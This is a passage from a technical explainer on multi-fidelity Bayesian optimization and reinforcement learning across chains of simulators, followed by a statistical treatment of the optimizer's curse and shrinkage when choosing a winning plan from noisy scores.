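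The protection can also slow a search down when the low-fidelity model is good. Mikkola and colleagues tuned a model of 100 decision trees that predicts the progress of diabetes, using a 10-tree version as the low-fidelity model. With one selection rule, rMFBO stayed close to the fast, unprotected multi-fidelity method. With another, it behaved more like ordinary optimization, and the unprotected method overtook it in the second half of the budget.

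### When the method beats ordinary Bayesian optimization

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues varied the cost and quality of the cheap model. They measured quality by R², the share of the variation in the costly model's scores that a straight-line fit to the cheap model's scores explains. Their target was 90% of the improvement that ordinary optimization achieved, and they recorded how much the multi-fidelity method reduced the cost of reaching it. The table shows results for the better of two selection rules. Branin and Park are standard test functions, and one run of the costly model has a cost of 1.

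| Task | Cost of a cheap run | R² | Budget saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 53% |
| Park | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 33% |
| Branin, worse cheap model | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −7% |
| Park, worse cheap model | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −11% |
| Porous materials for separating gases | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
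| Polarizability, worse cheap model | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% |

In the last row, the study gave the other selection rule the lowest possible score, −100%. On the two test functions, the savings also depended on the target, and the method cost more when it had to match the best result of ordinary optimization.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using the method when a cheap run costs less than a tenth of a costly one and R² is above 0.8. However, they computed R² from 100 plans spread evenly over the design space, and a cheap model can have a high R² across such plans but still misrank the best ones.

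Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, varied these two properties independently. They constructed low-fidelity sources for the polarizability task with different combinations of R² and overlap between the two levels' top ten candidates, giving 126 conditions. They then compared the standard Gaussian-process method with neural networks that learn from the low-fidelity data and are corrected using the high-fidelity data. The networks' advantage grew steeply as the overlap fell, but hardly changed with R². A team considering a Gaussian process should therefore check whether the two models agree on the best candidates, which requires some high-fidelity runs of good plans.

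Lee and colleagues also compared 15 statistical models on nine tasks. The standard Gaussian process was best on the smooth, two-variable Branin function but ranked near the bottom on four tasks with molecules and porous materials. For the gas-separation materials, its average final regret was 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best neural network. In one of the molecular tasks, R² was only 0.02 and a neural network still did better than the Gaussian process, so part of the network's advantage came from describing molecules better rather than from the cheap model.

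The gas-separation result is hard to reconcile with the 68% saving in the earlier study, which searched the same 608 materials with a Gaussian process and reached a regret close to zero early on. One difference is that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues let the software choose the fidelity of each run, while Lee and colleagues fixed the mix of low- and high-fidelity runs. The choice of kernel may matter too. Other work also finds that such details can determine the outcome. *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026) reports that one multi-fidelity rule performed far better than the others on a version of Branin, while two others converged at about the same rate as the ordinary method. A team can't rely on published R² thresholds alone to predict a saving. A trial on an old problem with known answers would be a better guide.

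### The costly model as the target

All these comparisons score plans at the top fidelity level. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) defines the objective as the function at that level, and notes that the final suggestion is usually the plan with the best score observed at that level. This is reasonable when the top level is a laboratory measurement. If it is a simulator, however, the method searches for the plan with the highest V2, and low regret does not show that the plan has a high true value.

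In Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' solvation energy and polarizability tasks, the top level consists of measurements on real molecules. For their gas-separation materials, the top level is a simulation that takes 230 minutes, and the lower-fidelity model is a simpler calculation that takes 15. The 68% saving for these materials is in finding the one that scores highest in the longer simulation. The researchers did not test whether that material separates gases best in reality.

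The discrepancy δ cannot reveal an error that both models make. If both score a plan 15 points too high, δ is zero, and more high-fidelity runs only reduce the fit's uncertainty around the wrong score. Because the method uses V2 as feedback, a team whose top-level model is a simulator also needs to test the winning plan separately, preferably with a mockup or another simulator whose results were never used in the fit.

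### Searching for a controller's failures

The same software can look for conditions in which a finished plan fails, a task called *falsification*. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, trained control policies for three simulated machines, then kept each policy fixed while the search varied the conditions. For a cart balancing a pole, it could change seven quantities, including the starting angle, the pole's length and the force of the motor. A safety score measured how far the cart and pole stayed within set limits on position, momentum and tilt, and a negative score meant a violation. The software looked for the lowest score, choosing both the conditions and the simulator for each run.

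A run cost 5 units on the costly simulator and 1 on the cheap one. The cheap simulator was the costly one with its readings either made noisy or rounded to two decimal places. The table gives the reduction in costly runs compared with ordinary Bayesian optimization.

| Machine | Reduction, noisy version | Reduction, rounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | up to 20% | 10% |
| Car on a steep hill | 24% | 12% |
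| Lunar lander | 23% | 20% |

These savings are modest. If 6 of 30 high-fidelity runs are replaced with low-fidelity ones, the total simulation effort falls by 16%, from 150 to 126. For the lander, the multi-fidelity searches found milder failures. Their lowest safety scores averaged −0.36 and −0.49, against −0.55 for the ordinary search, so a team looking for the worst case would have done better with only high-fidelity runs.

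Falsification usefully supplements checks under random conditions, because random sampling may miss a rare combination of a long pole and a strong motor. For the walking robot, it could find the worst friction or push. But it has the same limits as domain randomization, and the second simulator in this study does not remove them because it uses the same equations of motion as the first.

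## Reinforcement learning across a chain of simulators

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization reduces each run of a plan to a single score. But a control policy makes hundreds of decisions in one run, and each decision shows how the machine responds to one action in one situation. Some reinforcement learning methods use this information to decide, even mid-run, whether to continue in the current simulator, move to a higher-fidelity one or return to a lower-fidelity one.

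### States, actions and values

A *state* describes the present situation, such as a car's speed and its position on a track. The policy chooses an *action*, the car ends up in a new state, and the learning program receives a *reward*, say minus the number of seconds the car took over that stretch. Choosing the action with the largest immediate reward can go wrong, because a car that enters a bend fast may spin in the middle of it. Many methods therefore estimate the *value* of an action, which is the total reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible:

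Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ · expected value of the best action in the next state

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, and γ a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose γ is 0.95, and the rest of the lap is worth −3 after a clean bend and −20 after a spin. A fast entry takes 0.8 seconds and leads to a spin one time in ten, so its value is −0.8 + 0.95·(0.9·(−3) + 0.1·(−20)) = −5.3. A slow entry takes 1.0 second and never leads to a spin, so its value is −1.0 + 0.95·(−3) = −3.9, and the slow entry is better.

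If the program had the correct Q-value for every state and action, the best policy would be to take the action with the highest value in each state. It has to learn these values from samples, each of which is one action tried once in one state.

### Moving up and down the chain

*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) arranges simulators in a chain from least to most resource-intensive, with the real world at the top. A journal version, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning via Multifidelity Simulators*, followed in 2015. At each level, the program estimates the dynamics (which state follows from which action) and the rewards. It marks a state-action pair as "known" once it has enough samples. Until then, it assumes the pair has the highest possible value, which is the discounted sum of the maximum reward at every future step. With a maximum reward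 of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, that is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. This optimism leads the program to try untested actions until samples show they are worse than the alternatives.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program starts in the cheapest simulator and always takes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. When an action in some state becomes known, the program recalculates the values and copies the measured dynamics and reward to every level below.
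3. After a long enough run of steps that were all known, it moves up one level. It takes its learned values with it, adds a margin β to each, and uses them for unknown actions instead of the maximum.
4. If it is about to take an action that is still unknown one level down, and it has learned something new since it arrived, it first goes back down.

The length of the run in step 3 comes from the theory. It is 134 steps for a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1.

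Returning to a lower-fidelity simulator is useful when the policy that performed best there fails at a higher level of fidelity. Suppose the best policy in the simulator takes tight turns, but the real car spins out. The program copies the measured spin into the simulator and plans again there, so the search avoids such turns and can look for the next best policy without using the real car.

A small example by Cutler and colleagues shows the saving. It has one state and five actions, and an action becomes known after 20 samples. The first two actions have an average reward of 0.8 at the bottom and middle levels but 0.4 at the top. The next two average 0.8 at the bottom and 0.6 at the other two levels, and the last averages 0.1 at every level. The two actions that look best in the middle are therefore poor choices at the top.

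| Method | Bottom samples | Middle samples | Top samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up and down | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Moves up only | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Top level only | – | – | 100 |

The two-way method tests three actions at the top level, compared with four for the one-way method. The difference was larger in a simulated world where the program had to find a way around a puddle. The puddle had a gap at the middle level but not at the top, and the program at first learned to go through it. Across 1,000 runs, the two-way method needed fewer than half as many top-level samples as the one-way method, which had to explore nearly the whole puddle at the top level.

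### How a pessimistic simulator hides a good plan

The algorithm can tolerate a cheap simulator that is much too optimistic, but not one that is much too pessimistic. Cutler and colleagues require that

Q_high(s, a) − Q_low(s, a) ≤ β for every state s and action a

where both values assume the best possible behaviour afterwards. If the condition holds, they define the fidelity of the lower simulator as minus the largest gap between the two values, in either direction. If the condition fails for even one action, they set the fidelity to minus infinity.

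Suppose a moderate speed in a bend is worth 70 on the real car and a higher speed is worth 80. The simulated tyres have too little grip, so the simulator values the higher speed at only 50. With β = 10, the program estimates that the higher speed is worth at most 60 on the real car. Once it has measured 70 for the moderate speed, it never tries the faster one, so no real result can correct the underestimate. When the simulator overestimates an action, the program uses some higher-fidelity samples to try it and finds that it is worse than estimated.

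A larger margin gives more protection but excludes fewer actions. With β = 35, the program would try the higher speed, because 50 + 35 is more than 70. But even after measuring 80 for that speed, it would have to try every other action that the simulator values above 45. With β = 10, it only has to try those above 60. The margins also add up along the chain. With three levels and a margin of 10 at each step, the bottom level can safely exclude only actions that it values more than 20 below the real-world value of the best action.

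Cutler and colleagues argue that simulators used in practice are often optimistic, because simple ones assume that every manoeuvre succeeds. That is plausible for a simulator that leaves out skidding, but less so for one with guessed friction, which could be optimistic or pessimistic. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because that would require the optimal real-world values, which the program is trying to learn, so in practice people choose β by judgement.

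### Samples on a model car

Cutler and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 1/16-scale rally car on an indoor track. The bottom simulator assumed that the car followed its commanded path exactly. The middle one included wheel slip, with tyre parameters estimated from tests of the car. It was known to become noticeably less accurate above about 2.0 metres per second, but in the first experiment the algorithm chose among speeds from 2.0 to 3.5 metres per second.

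In that experiment the program chose a turning radius, a speed for bends and a speed for straights from five values each, giving 125 combinations. It counted a combination as known only after trying it twice on the real car, so learning without simulators would have taken at least 250 trials. Both the two-way and the one-way method found the best policy within 60 trials, and the two-way method used fewer than half as many trials as the one-way method. In the second experiment the program chose a new radius and speed for each of the four segments of a lap, and the two-way method needed 35% fewer real samples than the one-way method. Lap times were about 3.7 seconds in every case. These results are averages over only three learning runs per method.

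The guarantee covers real performance because the top level is reality. If the fidelity condition holds, with high probability every action the program takes on the real car is either near-optimal or leads to something it could not have learned in a simulator. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022), which builds on the same framework to search for failures, notes that one-way and two-way methods have the same upper bound on top-level samples, so the proven advantage is smaller than the measured one. The guarantee also assumes that the state includes everything that affects the car's response, and the car's state consisted of four quantities.

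This procedure has no separate check before real trials, because they are part of the search and the program is designed to try actions whose outcome is uncertain. This is a small risk with a toy car, which someone can put back on the track in a minute if it slides off. For a full-size humanoid or an aircraft, the team would probably put its best simulator at the top of the chain, in place of the real machine, and the guarantee would then hold only for that simulator.

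In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning for robots through efficient simulator sampling*, Cutler added a second method for continuous states and actions that uses simulator data as prior information for learning in the real world. He tested it on a propeller-driven pendulum and a drifting robotic car.

### Replacing the table with a Gaussian process

In the version for the model car, the program learns about each state and action separately, so samples at one speed give no information about a slightly higher one. Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used Gaussian processes to predict the results of untried actions from those of similar actions already tried. The standard deviation of the prediction replaces the labels "known" and "unknown".

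Two thresholds control when the program moves between levels. Before each action, the program looks up the standard deviation for that action one level down. If this is above the first threshold, it moves down and gathers samples there. It moves up when the standard deviations of its last few actions add up to less than the second threshold. In a test with a wheeled robot, the first threshold was 15 and the second was 60 over five actions, so the program moved up when the average fell below 12.

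In the first experiment, the lower level was a 21 by 21 grid with a point robot and two walls. The upper level was the physics simulator Gazebo, with a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and four walls. The program switched between the two, taking most of its samples in the grid at first and in Gazebo later. It needed fewer Gazebo samples than the original algorithm or either of two methods that learned only in Gazebo.

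Suryan and colleagues then lowered the grid's fidelity by adding random noise to its movements. The program needed more samples in total, and a larger share of them came from Gazebo. So the less accurate the lower-fidelity simulator is, the less it reduces the need for the higher-fidelity one. But noise is the easiest kind of error for this method to detect, because it raises the standard deviations on which both thresholds depend, while a systematic error leaves them small. The grid's two missing walls were a systematic error, but the experiment varied only the noise.

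Gazebo was the top level, so these results show how well the program learned to fly in Gazebo. In the second experiment the top level was reality. A Pioneer robot drove along a corridor, using seven laser distances as its state. Whenever the program returned to the simulator, it rearranged the simulated obstacles to match the real robot's latest distance measurements. The robot reached the highest average reward with fewer real samples than when it learned without a simulator or continued from a policy trained on 100 simulated samples. There were only two trials, and Suryan and colleagues had not yet proved a limit on the number of samples for either version.

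### A fast quadrotor

*Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning* (Ryou, Wang and Karaman, 2023) combines reinforcement learning with multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization. The quadrotor has to pass through a series of points as fast as possible while the remaining points shift. The policy, a neural network, decides how long each leg should take. Shorter times earn more reward, but below some limit the quadrotor can no longer follow the path.

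Finding the limit of what the drone can fly takes the most resources. A Gaussian process predicts whether the drone can fly a proposed path, using results from a simple dynamics model, a more complex simulation and real flights. Bayesian optimization selects the paths with the most uncertain predictions and tests them in the complex simulation or in real flights. The policy learns from the Gaussian process's predictions. The fastest paths lie at the drone's limit, where a small simulator error can make the difference between success and failure, so it makes sense to use the real flights there.

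Compared with a standard method that minimizes abrupt changes in motion, the policy reduced flight time by 4.7% on average and by up to 25%. It also computes a new path in about 2 milliseconds, while the standard method takes several minutes. In the version trained with real flights, those flights are the top level of the chain. The evidence for this version comes from simulated and real test flights and covers the kinds of paths flown in them.

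### Correcting a costly average with cheap runs

All these methods use the cheap simulator to decide what to try. A *control variate* uses it only to remove noise from costly results.

Suppose a policy averages 62 points over ten episodes in the high-fidelity simulator. The program repeats the same ten episodes in the low-fidelity simulator, with the same starting positions and random pushes, and the policy averages 75. Over another 10,000 low-fidelity episodes, it averages 70. The ten episodes were evidently easier than usual, by 5 points in the low-fidelity simulator. If high-fidelity scores typically change by 0.8 points for each one-point change in low-fidelity scores, the corrected estimate is 62 − 0.8·(75 − 70) = 58. The low-fidelity simulator scores this policy far too high, but both of its averages contain the same overstatement, so the subtraction removes it.

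In symbols, the corrected score is

Z = X_high + c·(X_low − μ_low)

where X_high and X_low are the scores of a matched pair of episodes and μ_low is the cheap simulator's long-run average. The term in brackets averages zero, so Z has the same expected value as X_high for any fixed *c*. Its variance is

Var(Z) = Var(X_high) + 2c·Cov(X_high, X_low) + c²·Var(X_low)

This is a parabola in *c* with its minimum at c = −Cov(X_high, X_low)/Var(X_low), and putting that back in gives

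Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²)·Var(X_high)

where ρ now stands for the correlation between the matched scores. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is as good as having about five times as many costly episodes. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. These are the best possible figures, since they assume that μ_low is exact and *c* is right. The sign of the correlation does not matter. The same formula can combine simulated and real tests of one finished plan.

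### Multi-fidelity policy gradients

Some learning methods adjust the policy network directly instead of deriving a policy from the values. They run episodes to estimate the *policy gradient*, which shows how to change each parameter to raise the expected reward. This estimate is very noisy when there are few episodes. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise with a control variate. Before each update, the program runs a few episodes in the high-fidelity environment and repeats them in the low-fidelity simulator, with the same starting states and the same random variation in the actions. It then runs many more low-fidelity episodes to estimate the low-fidelity mean, μ_low.

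Under standard assumptions, they proved that learning converges to a locally optimal policy in the high-fidelity environment, meaning one that no small change would improve. This holds however inaccurate the low-fidelity simulator is, and learning is also faster than with high-fidelity data alone if the matched episodes are correlated at all. The method needs no condition like β because it never uses the low-fidelity simulator to rule anything out. But the proof covers whichever environment supplies the high-fidelity episodes, which may be the real world or an accurate simulator. If it is a simulator, learning can converge to a policy that exploits that simulator's errors.

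In simulated robot tasks with small or moderate differences between the two simulators, the method consistently beat learning from high-fidelity data alone. When the low-fidelity data were harmful, its performance fell the least of the methods tested. Methods that learned more directly from the low-fidelity data sometimes did better but also failed much more severely. In another test, the low-fidelity simulator used the high-fidelity reward with its sign reversed, so good behaviour earned the lowest score. The method still worked, as the formula suggests it should.

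These experiments used the classical learning algorithm REINFORCE. Most robot training on graphics processors now uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from short pieces of episodes and reuses each batch of data for several updates. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (October 2026) adapted the control variate to PPO in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a humanoid and a four-legged robot on flat and rough ground in the simulator Isaac Lab, with 8 to 512 high-fidelity copies of each robot instead of the usual 4,096. The low-fidelity version had simpler collision shapes, longer time steps and fewer solver iterations.

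The new method beat PPO trained on the same amount of high-fidelity data in 14 of 16 combinations of task and high-fidelity data budget, and was never clearly worse. On the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much high-fidelity data at the three smallest budgets. On the four-legged robot, where policies trained in the low-fidelity simulator already worked well in the high-fidelity one, methods that relied more on the low-fidelity data gained more from it.

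The high-fidelity level in these 16 tests is a simulator, and the low-fidelity level is a simplified copy of it. Two versions of one simulator produce highly correlated episodes, which helps a control variate but would make the high-fidelity version a poor check on plans from the low-fidelity one.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method with a real robot arm as the top level. The arm had to pick up a cube, starting from a policy that succeeded almost every time in simulation but only 40% of the time in reality. Each run used 320 real episodes, split into 80 updates of four episodes each. After training, the arm succeeded in 91.7% of 60 test episodes, compared with 55.0% for PPO trained on real episodes alone. The worst of the method's three runs reached 90%, while the best run trained on real episodes alone reached 70%. During training, the policy's success rate in simulation fell towards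 its real one, which suggests that it was losing behaviours that worked only in the simulator.

### When the correlation is weak

A control variate with a badly estimated *c* can add noise. When Liu and colleagues simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO, the correction increased the variance in most updates, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000, and the robot learned less than with any other version they tried. That version did not recalculate *c* as the policy changed and applied the correction without testing whether it helped.

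The full method does both. Matched episodes can drift apart until one robot has fallen and the other is still walking, so the program keeps them correlated by resetting the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity robot's state at short intervals. It also tests whether the correlation differs from zero at 90% confidence and whether the correction reduces the variance in the current data. If either test fails, the program sets *c* to zero and learns from the high-fidelity data alone. Removing both the recalculation and the tests made learning collapse at one of the budgets, while removing only one of them did limited damage.

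On the real arm, the correlation between the two levels was only about 0.17 when the program compared them moment by moment, because the simulated arm tended to grasp the cube earlier. A correlation of 0.17 would remove about 3% of the variance. Comparing totals for whole episodes raised the correlation to about 0.6, which removes up to 36%.

Resetting the low-fidelity simulator also weakens the theory. The matched low-fidelity runs restart repeatedly from states the robot has reached in the high-fidelity environment, while the runs that estimate μ_low proceed without these resets. The two sets of runs can have different averages, so the correction may no longer average zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that avoiding it without losing some of the noise reduction is an open problem. The experiments therefore support the new version more strongly than the earlier proof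 does.

A weaker correlation between the simulators also calls for fewer low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run. Under idealized assumptions, the best number is √(k·ρ²/(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation and *k* is the compute used by a high-fidelity run divided by that used by a low-fidelity run. If *k* is 10, this gives 6.5 low-fidelity runs at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.5. At 0.3 it falls just below 1, and the low-fidelity simulator is no longer worth using for this purpose.

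### Recorded real data and several simulators

Sometimes a team has recordings of the real system but can't run new policies on it. Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, combined such recordings with simulators that differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need. Their method first trains several policies, each on a random half of the recordings, with a penalty against overvaluing actions that the recordings do not support. In each later round, it chooses the simulator expected to give the most information, per unit of computation, about which policy is best. If no simulator offers enough information for the computation it needs, the method uses the most accurate one. It then trains all the policies further on the recordings and the new simulated data, giving more weight to simulated movements that are rated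 realistic by a classifier trained to tell real data from simulated data.

Sifaou and Simeone proved that the average regret per unit of budget shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, assuming that the most accurate simulator is identical to the real environment. If the two differ, the proof gives no assurance about real performance, and a team that cannot run new policies on the real system cannot directly measure the difference.

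Their experiment did not use a physical robot either. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo, stood in for reality, and the less accurate simulators were copies with gravity 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times as strong. With 250,000 recorded samples and three policies, the method earned more reward at every budget than using only the least accurate or only the most accurate simulator. Spreading the budget evenly over all levels came close when the budget was large. Wrong gravity affects every movement, so the recordings contain plenty of evidence of it. If an error appeared only in movements missing from the recordings, such as the falls missing from Singh's 200 seconds of walking, the classifier would have no real data to compare with.

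## How many candidates to promote, and how far to trust the winner's score

A team that uses the check as a gate has to decide how many plans to promote and what performance to expect from the plan with the best check score (V2). That score is usually too high, because choosing the best of several check scores favours plans that the check overestimates, just as the search favours plans that the lower-fidelity model overestimates.

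### Why the best score is too high

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and calculated its size in a simple case. Suppose three plans all have a true value of 0, and each score has an independent error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and the largest of three such errors averages 0.85.

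The figure follows from the distribution of a maximum. The largest of *n* scores is below *v* only if all *n* are, which has probability Φ(v)^n. Its average is therefore

κ(n) = ∫ v · n · Φ(v)^(n−1) · φ(v) dv

where Φ and φ describe the standard bell curve, as in the formula for expected improvement. For three plans the integral equals 3/(2√π), or 0.85. It is 1.54 for ten plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the overstatement is κ(n)·σ.

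Equal true values are the worst case. If the true values differ, the best plan often wins because of its higher true value. The table shows the results for three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ.

| Δ | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These overstatement figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Because of a simulation error, the original article gave figures that were much too low, such as 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2.

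Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overstatement is never negative, whatever the true values are. Call the plan with the highest score the winner and the plan with the highest true value the best. Then

V_winner − μ_winner ≥ V_winner − μ_best ≥ V_best − μ_best

The first step holds because no true value exceeds μ_best, and the second because no score exceeds V_winner. The last difference averages zero because each plan's score equals its true value on average and the scores don't affect which plan is best.

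An error that affects all candidates equally leaves their order unchanged, so it does not add to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good plans, where each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The winner's score is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always the same, in which case the average overstatement is zero.

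### The curse returns at the check

Suppose a search has scored 1,000 plans whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The errors of V1 have variance 1 and those of V2 have variance 0.25. The true values and both sets of errors are normally distributed and independent. The team promotes the ten plans with the highest V1 scores, then picks whichever of the ten has the highest V2 score.

1. V1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the promoted plans an average V1 of 3.77. Half the variance of V1 comes from true value, so their average true value is half of 3.77, or 1.88.
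2. The true values of these ten plans still vary. The part that V1 cannot predict has variance 0.5. The part that V1 does predict adds only about 0.05, because the ten plans have similar scores. The total is 0.55.
3. The check's error adds 0.25, so V2 has variance 0.80 and standard deviation 0.89 among the ten.
4. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, a lead of 1.38. Error makes up 0.25/0.80 = 31% of the variance and therefore 31% of the lead, or 0.43. The other 0.95 is real.

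The winner has a V2 of about 1.88 + 1.38 = 3.26 and a true value of about 2.83. For 100 promoted plans, the average true value in step 1 is only 1.24, but the factor in step 4 rises to 2.51. The table compares these cases with promoting a single plan or all 1,000.

| Plans promoted | Winner's V2 | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 2.83 | about 0.4 |
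| 100 | 3.53 | 2.85 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | about 0.7 |

The rows for 10 and 100 are approximate because the calculation treats the promoted plans' scores as a bell curve, although the selection has cut off one side of it. The real gain from promoting 100 plans instead of 10 may be closer to 0.1 than to 0.02, which is still very little for 90 more check runs. Promoting 10 plans instead of only the top one raises the true value by about 0.5.

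Promoting 100 plans also makes a false pass more likely. With a threshold of 3.4, the average winner among ten plans would fail and the average winner among 100 would pass, although the two are almost equally good. A team that keeps promoting plans until one passes has the same problem.

Promoting more plans is worthwhile when the lower-fidelity model is poor. If V1's error variance is 4 instead of 1, the same steps give a true value of about 2.4 for ten promoted plans and 2.8 for 100.

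### Measurements on language models

In general, if the promoted plans' true values have variance s² and the check's errors have variance σ², the winner of *k* promoted plans has an average overstatement of

κ(k) · σ² / √(s² + σ²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived an equivalent formula and compared it with measurements. Their plans were written instructions for a language model. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of the current instruction. A program scored them on the same set of test questions every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the program's score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high, depending on the task and model. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

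For rewrites accepted in the first round, before any question had been reused, the formula predicted the overstatement after an adjustment for the program keeping only apparent improvements. With 16 questions, the prediction averaged 9.0 points and the measured value 9.1. In single settings the prediction could be several points off. On one task it was 7.0, against a measured 12.9. The formula is therefore useful for deciding how many test runs to plan, but less so for correcting a single score.

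The effect also appeared in GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions from a banking task, GEPA's scores indicated a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

### Shrinkage and combined scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each score toward the average of comparable plans. If comparable plans have average true value *m* and variance s², and the score has error variance σ², the corrected estimate is

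m + (s² / (s² + σ²)) · (score − m)

In the example with 1,000 plans, the factor for V1 is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The highest V1 averages 4.58, which shrinks to 2.29, the average true value of that plan. The formula does not include the number of candidates, but it still corrects for the higher scores that a larger search finds, because it takes more off a higher score. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) shows that, in general, choosing a plan by its score does not change the correct estimate of its value if the *prior*, the assumed distribution of true values, is right.

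Shrinkage needs no runs beyond those used to estimate the variances. It can also change the ranking if some scores are more accurate than others. Suppose the true scores of comparable walking policies average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. One policy scores 80 with a standard error of 10, and another scores 72 with a standard error of 5. Shrinkage halves the first score's distance from the average, reducing it to 65, but reduces the second only to 67.6, so the second policy is the better choice.

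If all the errors are the same size, shrinkage improves the forecast without changing the candidates' order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the right correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to choose the best option.

After the check, each promoted plan has two scores, and both contain information. In the example, the best estimate weights each score by the inverse of its error variance and includes the prior in the same way:

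estimate = (1·0 + 1·V1 + 4·V2) / (1 + 1 + 4)

The 0 is the prior mean. A plan with V1 = 4.6 and V2 = 3.1 gets a combined estimate of 2.83, which beats the 2.70 for a plan with V1 = 3.4 and V2 = 3.2. Ranking by both scores takes no extra simulator runs, but with ten promoted plans it raises the winner's true value by only about 0.01, because V2 is much more accurate than V1. The larger benefit is that the combined estimate is already shrunk toward the prior mean. The estimate assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so an error common to both would count as agreement.

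Hu and Tang found a similar limit when they shrank the gains reported by 151 runs with 16 test questions. This removed most of the average overstatement, but the averages for individual settings were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. Part of the error affected all candidates equally, so its size can't be estimated from the differences between them.

### Where the prior comes from

The obvious objection to shrinkage is that the prior is itself a guess. Ben-Haim raises it by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. His alternative is to choose the plan whose score could be wrong by the most while the plan still meets the requirement:

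margin = (score − required value) / size of the error

If the two policies above have to reach 60, the one that scored 80 has a margin of 2.0 and the one that scored 72 has a margin of 2.4, so this rule also selects the lower-scoring one. The rule requires no prior, but it does require the size of the errors. The winner's margin also grows with the number of candidates, even when none of them is good.

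Using the raw score also means guessing a prior, in this case one with infinite variance, under which a walking policy is as likely to be worth a million points as 50. Any team that knows its subject can choose a more realistic prior.

The team can also estimate the prior from its own runs by scoring a random sample of candidates in both models and fitting a straight line that predicts V2 from V1. If the errors are independent, the slope of that line is the shrinkage factor for V1. In the example the slope is 0.5, and 50 random plans would measure it with a standard error of about 0.09. Repeating plans in the lower-fidelity model alone is not enough, because repeats show only the noise, and the team would mistake systematic errors for real differences between plans.

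The promoted plans provide a further test without extra simulator runs. The team chose them by V1, so errors in V2 did not affect the choice and selection did not inflate their average V2. If ten plans average 3.77 in the lower-fidelity model (V1) and 1.9 in the higher-fidelity one (V2), multiplying V1 by about one half is right for plans of this kind.

A wrong prior distorts the estimates less once the team has the check scores. If the team believes the true values have variance 4 when the variance is really 1, it would estimate the value of the plan with the highest V1 at 3.67 instead of 2.29. For the winner of ten promoted plans, ranked by both scores, it would estimate about 3.2 instead of 2.8. If it believes the variance is 0.25, both estimates are too low, at 0.9 for the plan with the highest V1 and 1.9 for the winner of the ten.

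Hu and Tang's results suggest caution about using an estimated prior to make decisions. Hu and Tang tested a rule that accepted a rewrite of the instructions only if its shrunk gain was positive, with a prior estimated from earlier pilot runs. Over complete runs with 16 questions, the instructions ended 2.1 points worse than under a rule that accepted any apparent improvement, though this average difference could be due to chance. Their rule was clearly worse on a set of arithmetic problems for which the prior came from a single pilot run.

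### A fresh run and a better allocation of runs

Rerunning the winning plan in the higher-fidelity simulator with new random seeds removes the overstatement due to luck from its score, as it does in the lower-fidelity one, if the team uses only the new score. Averaging the old and new scores would keep half of that overstatement, and choosing among several plans by their new scores would bring some of it back.

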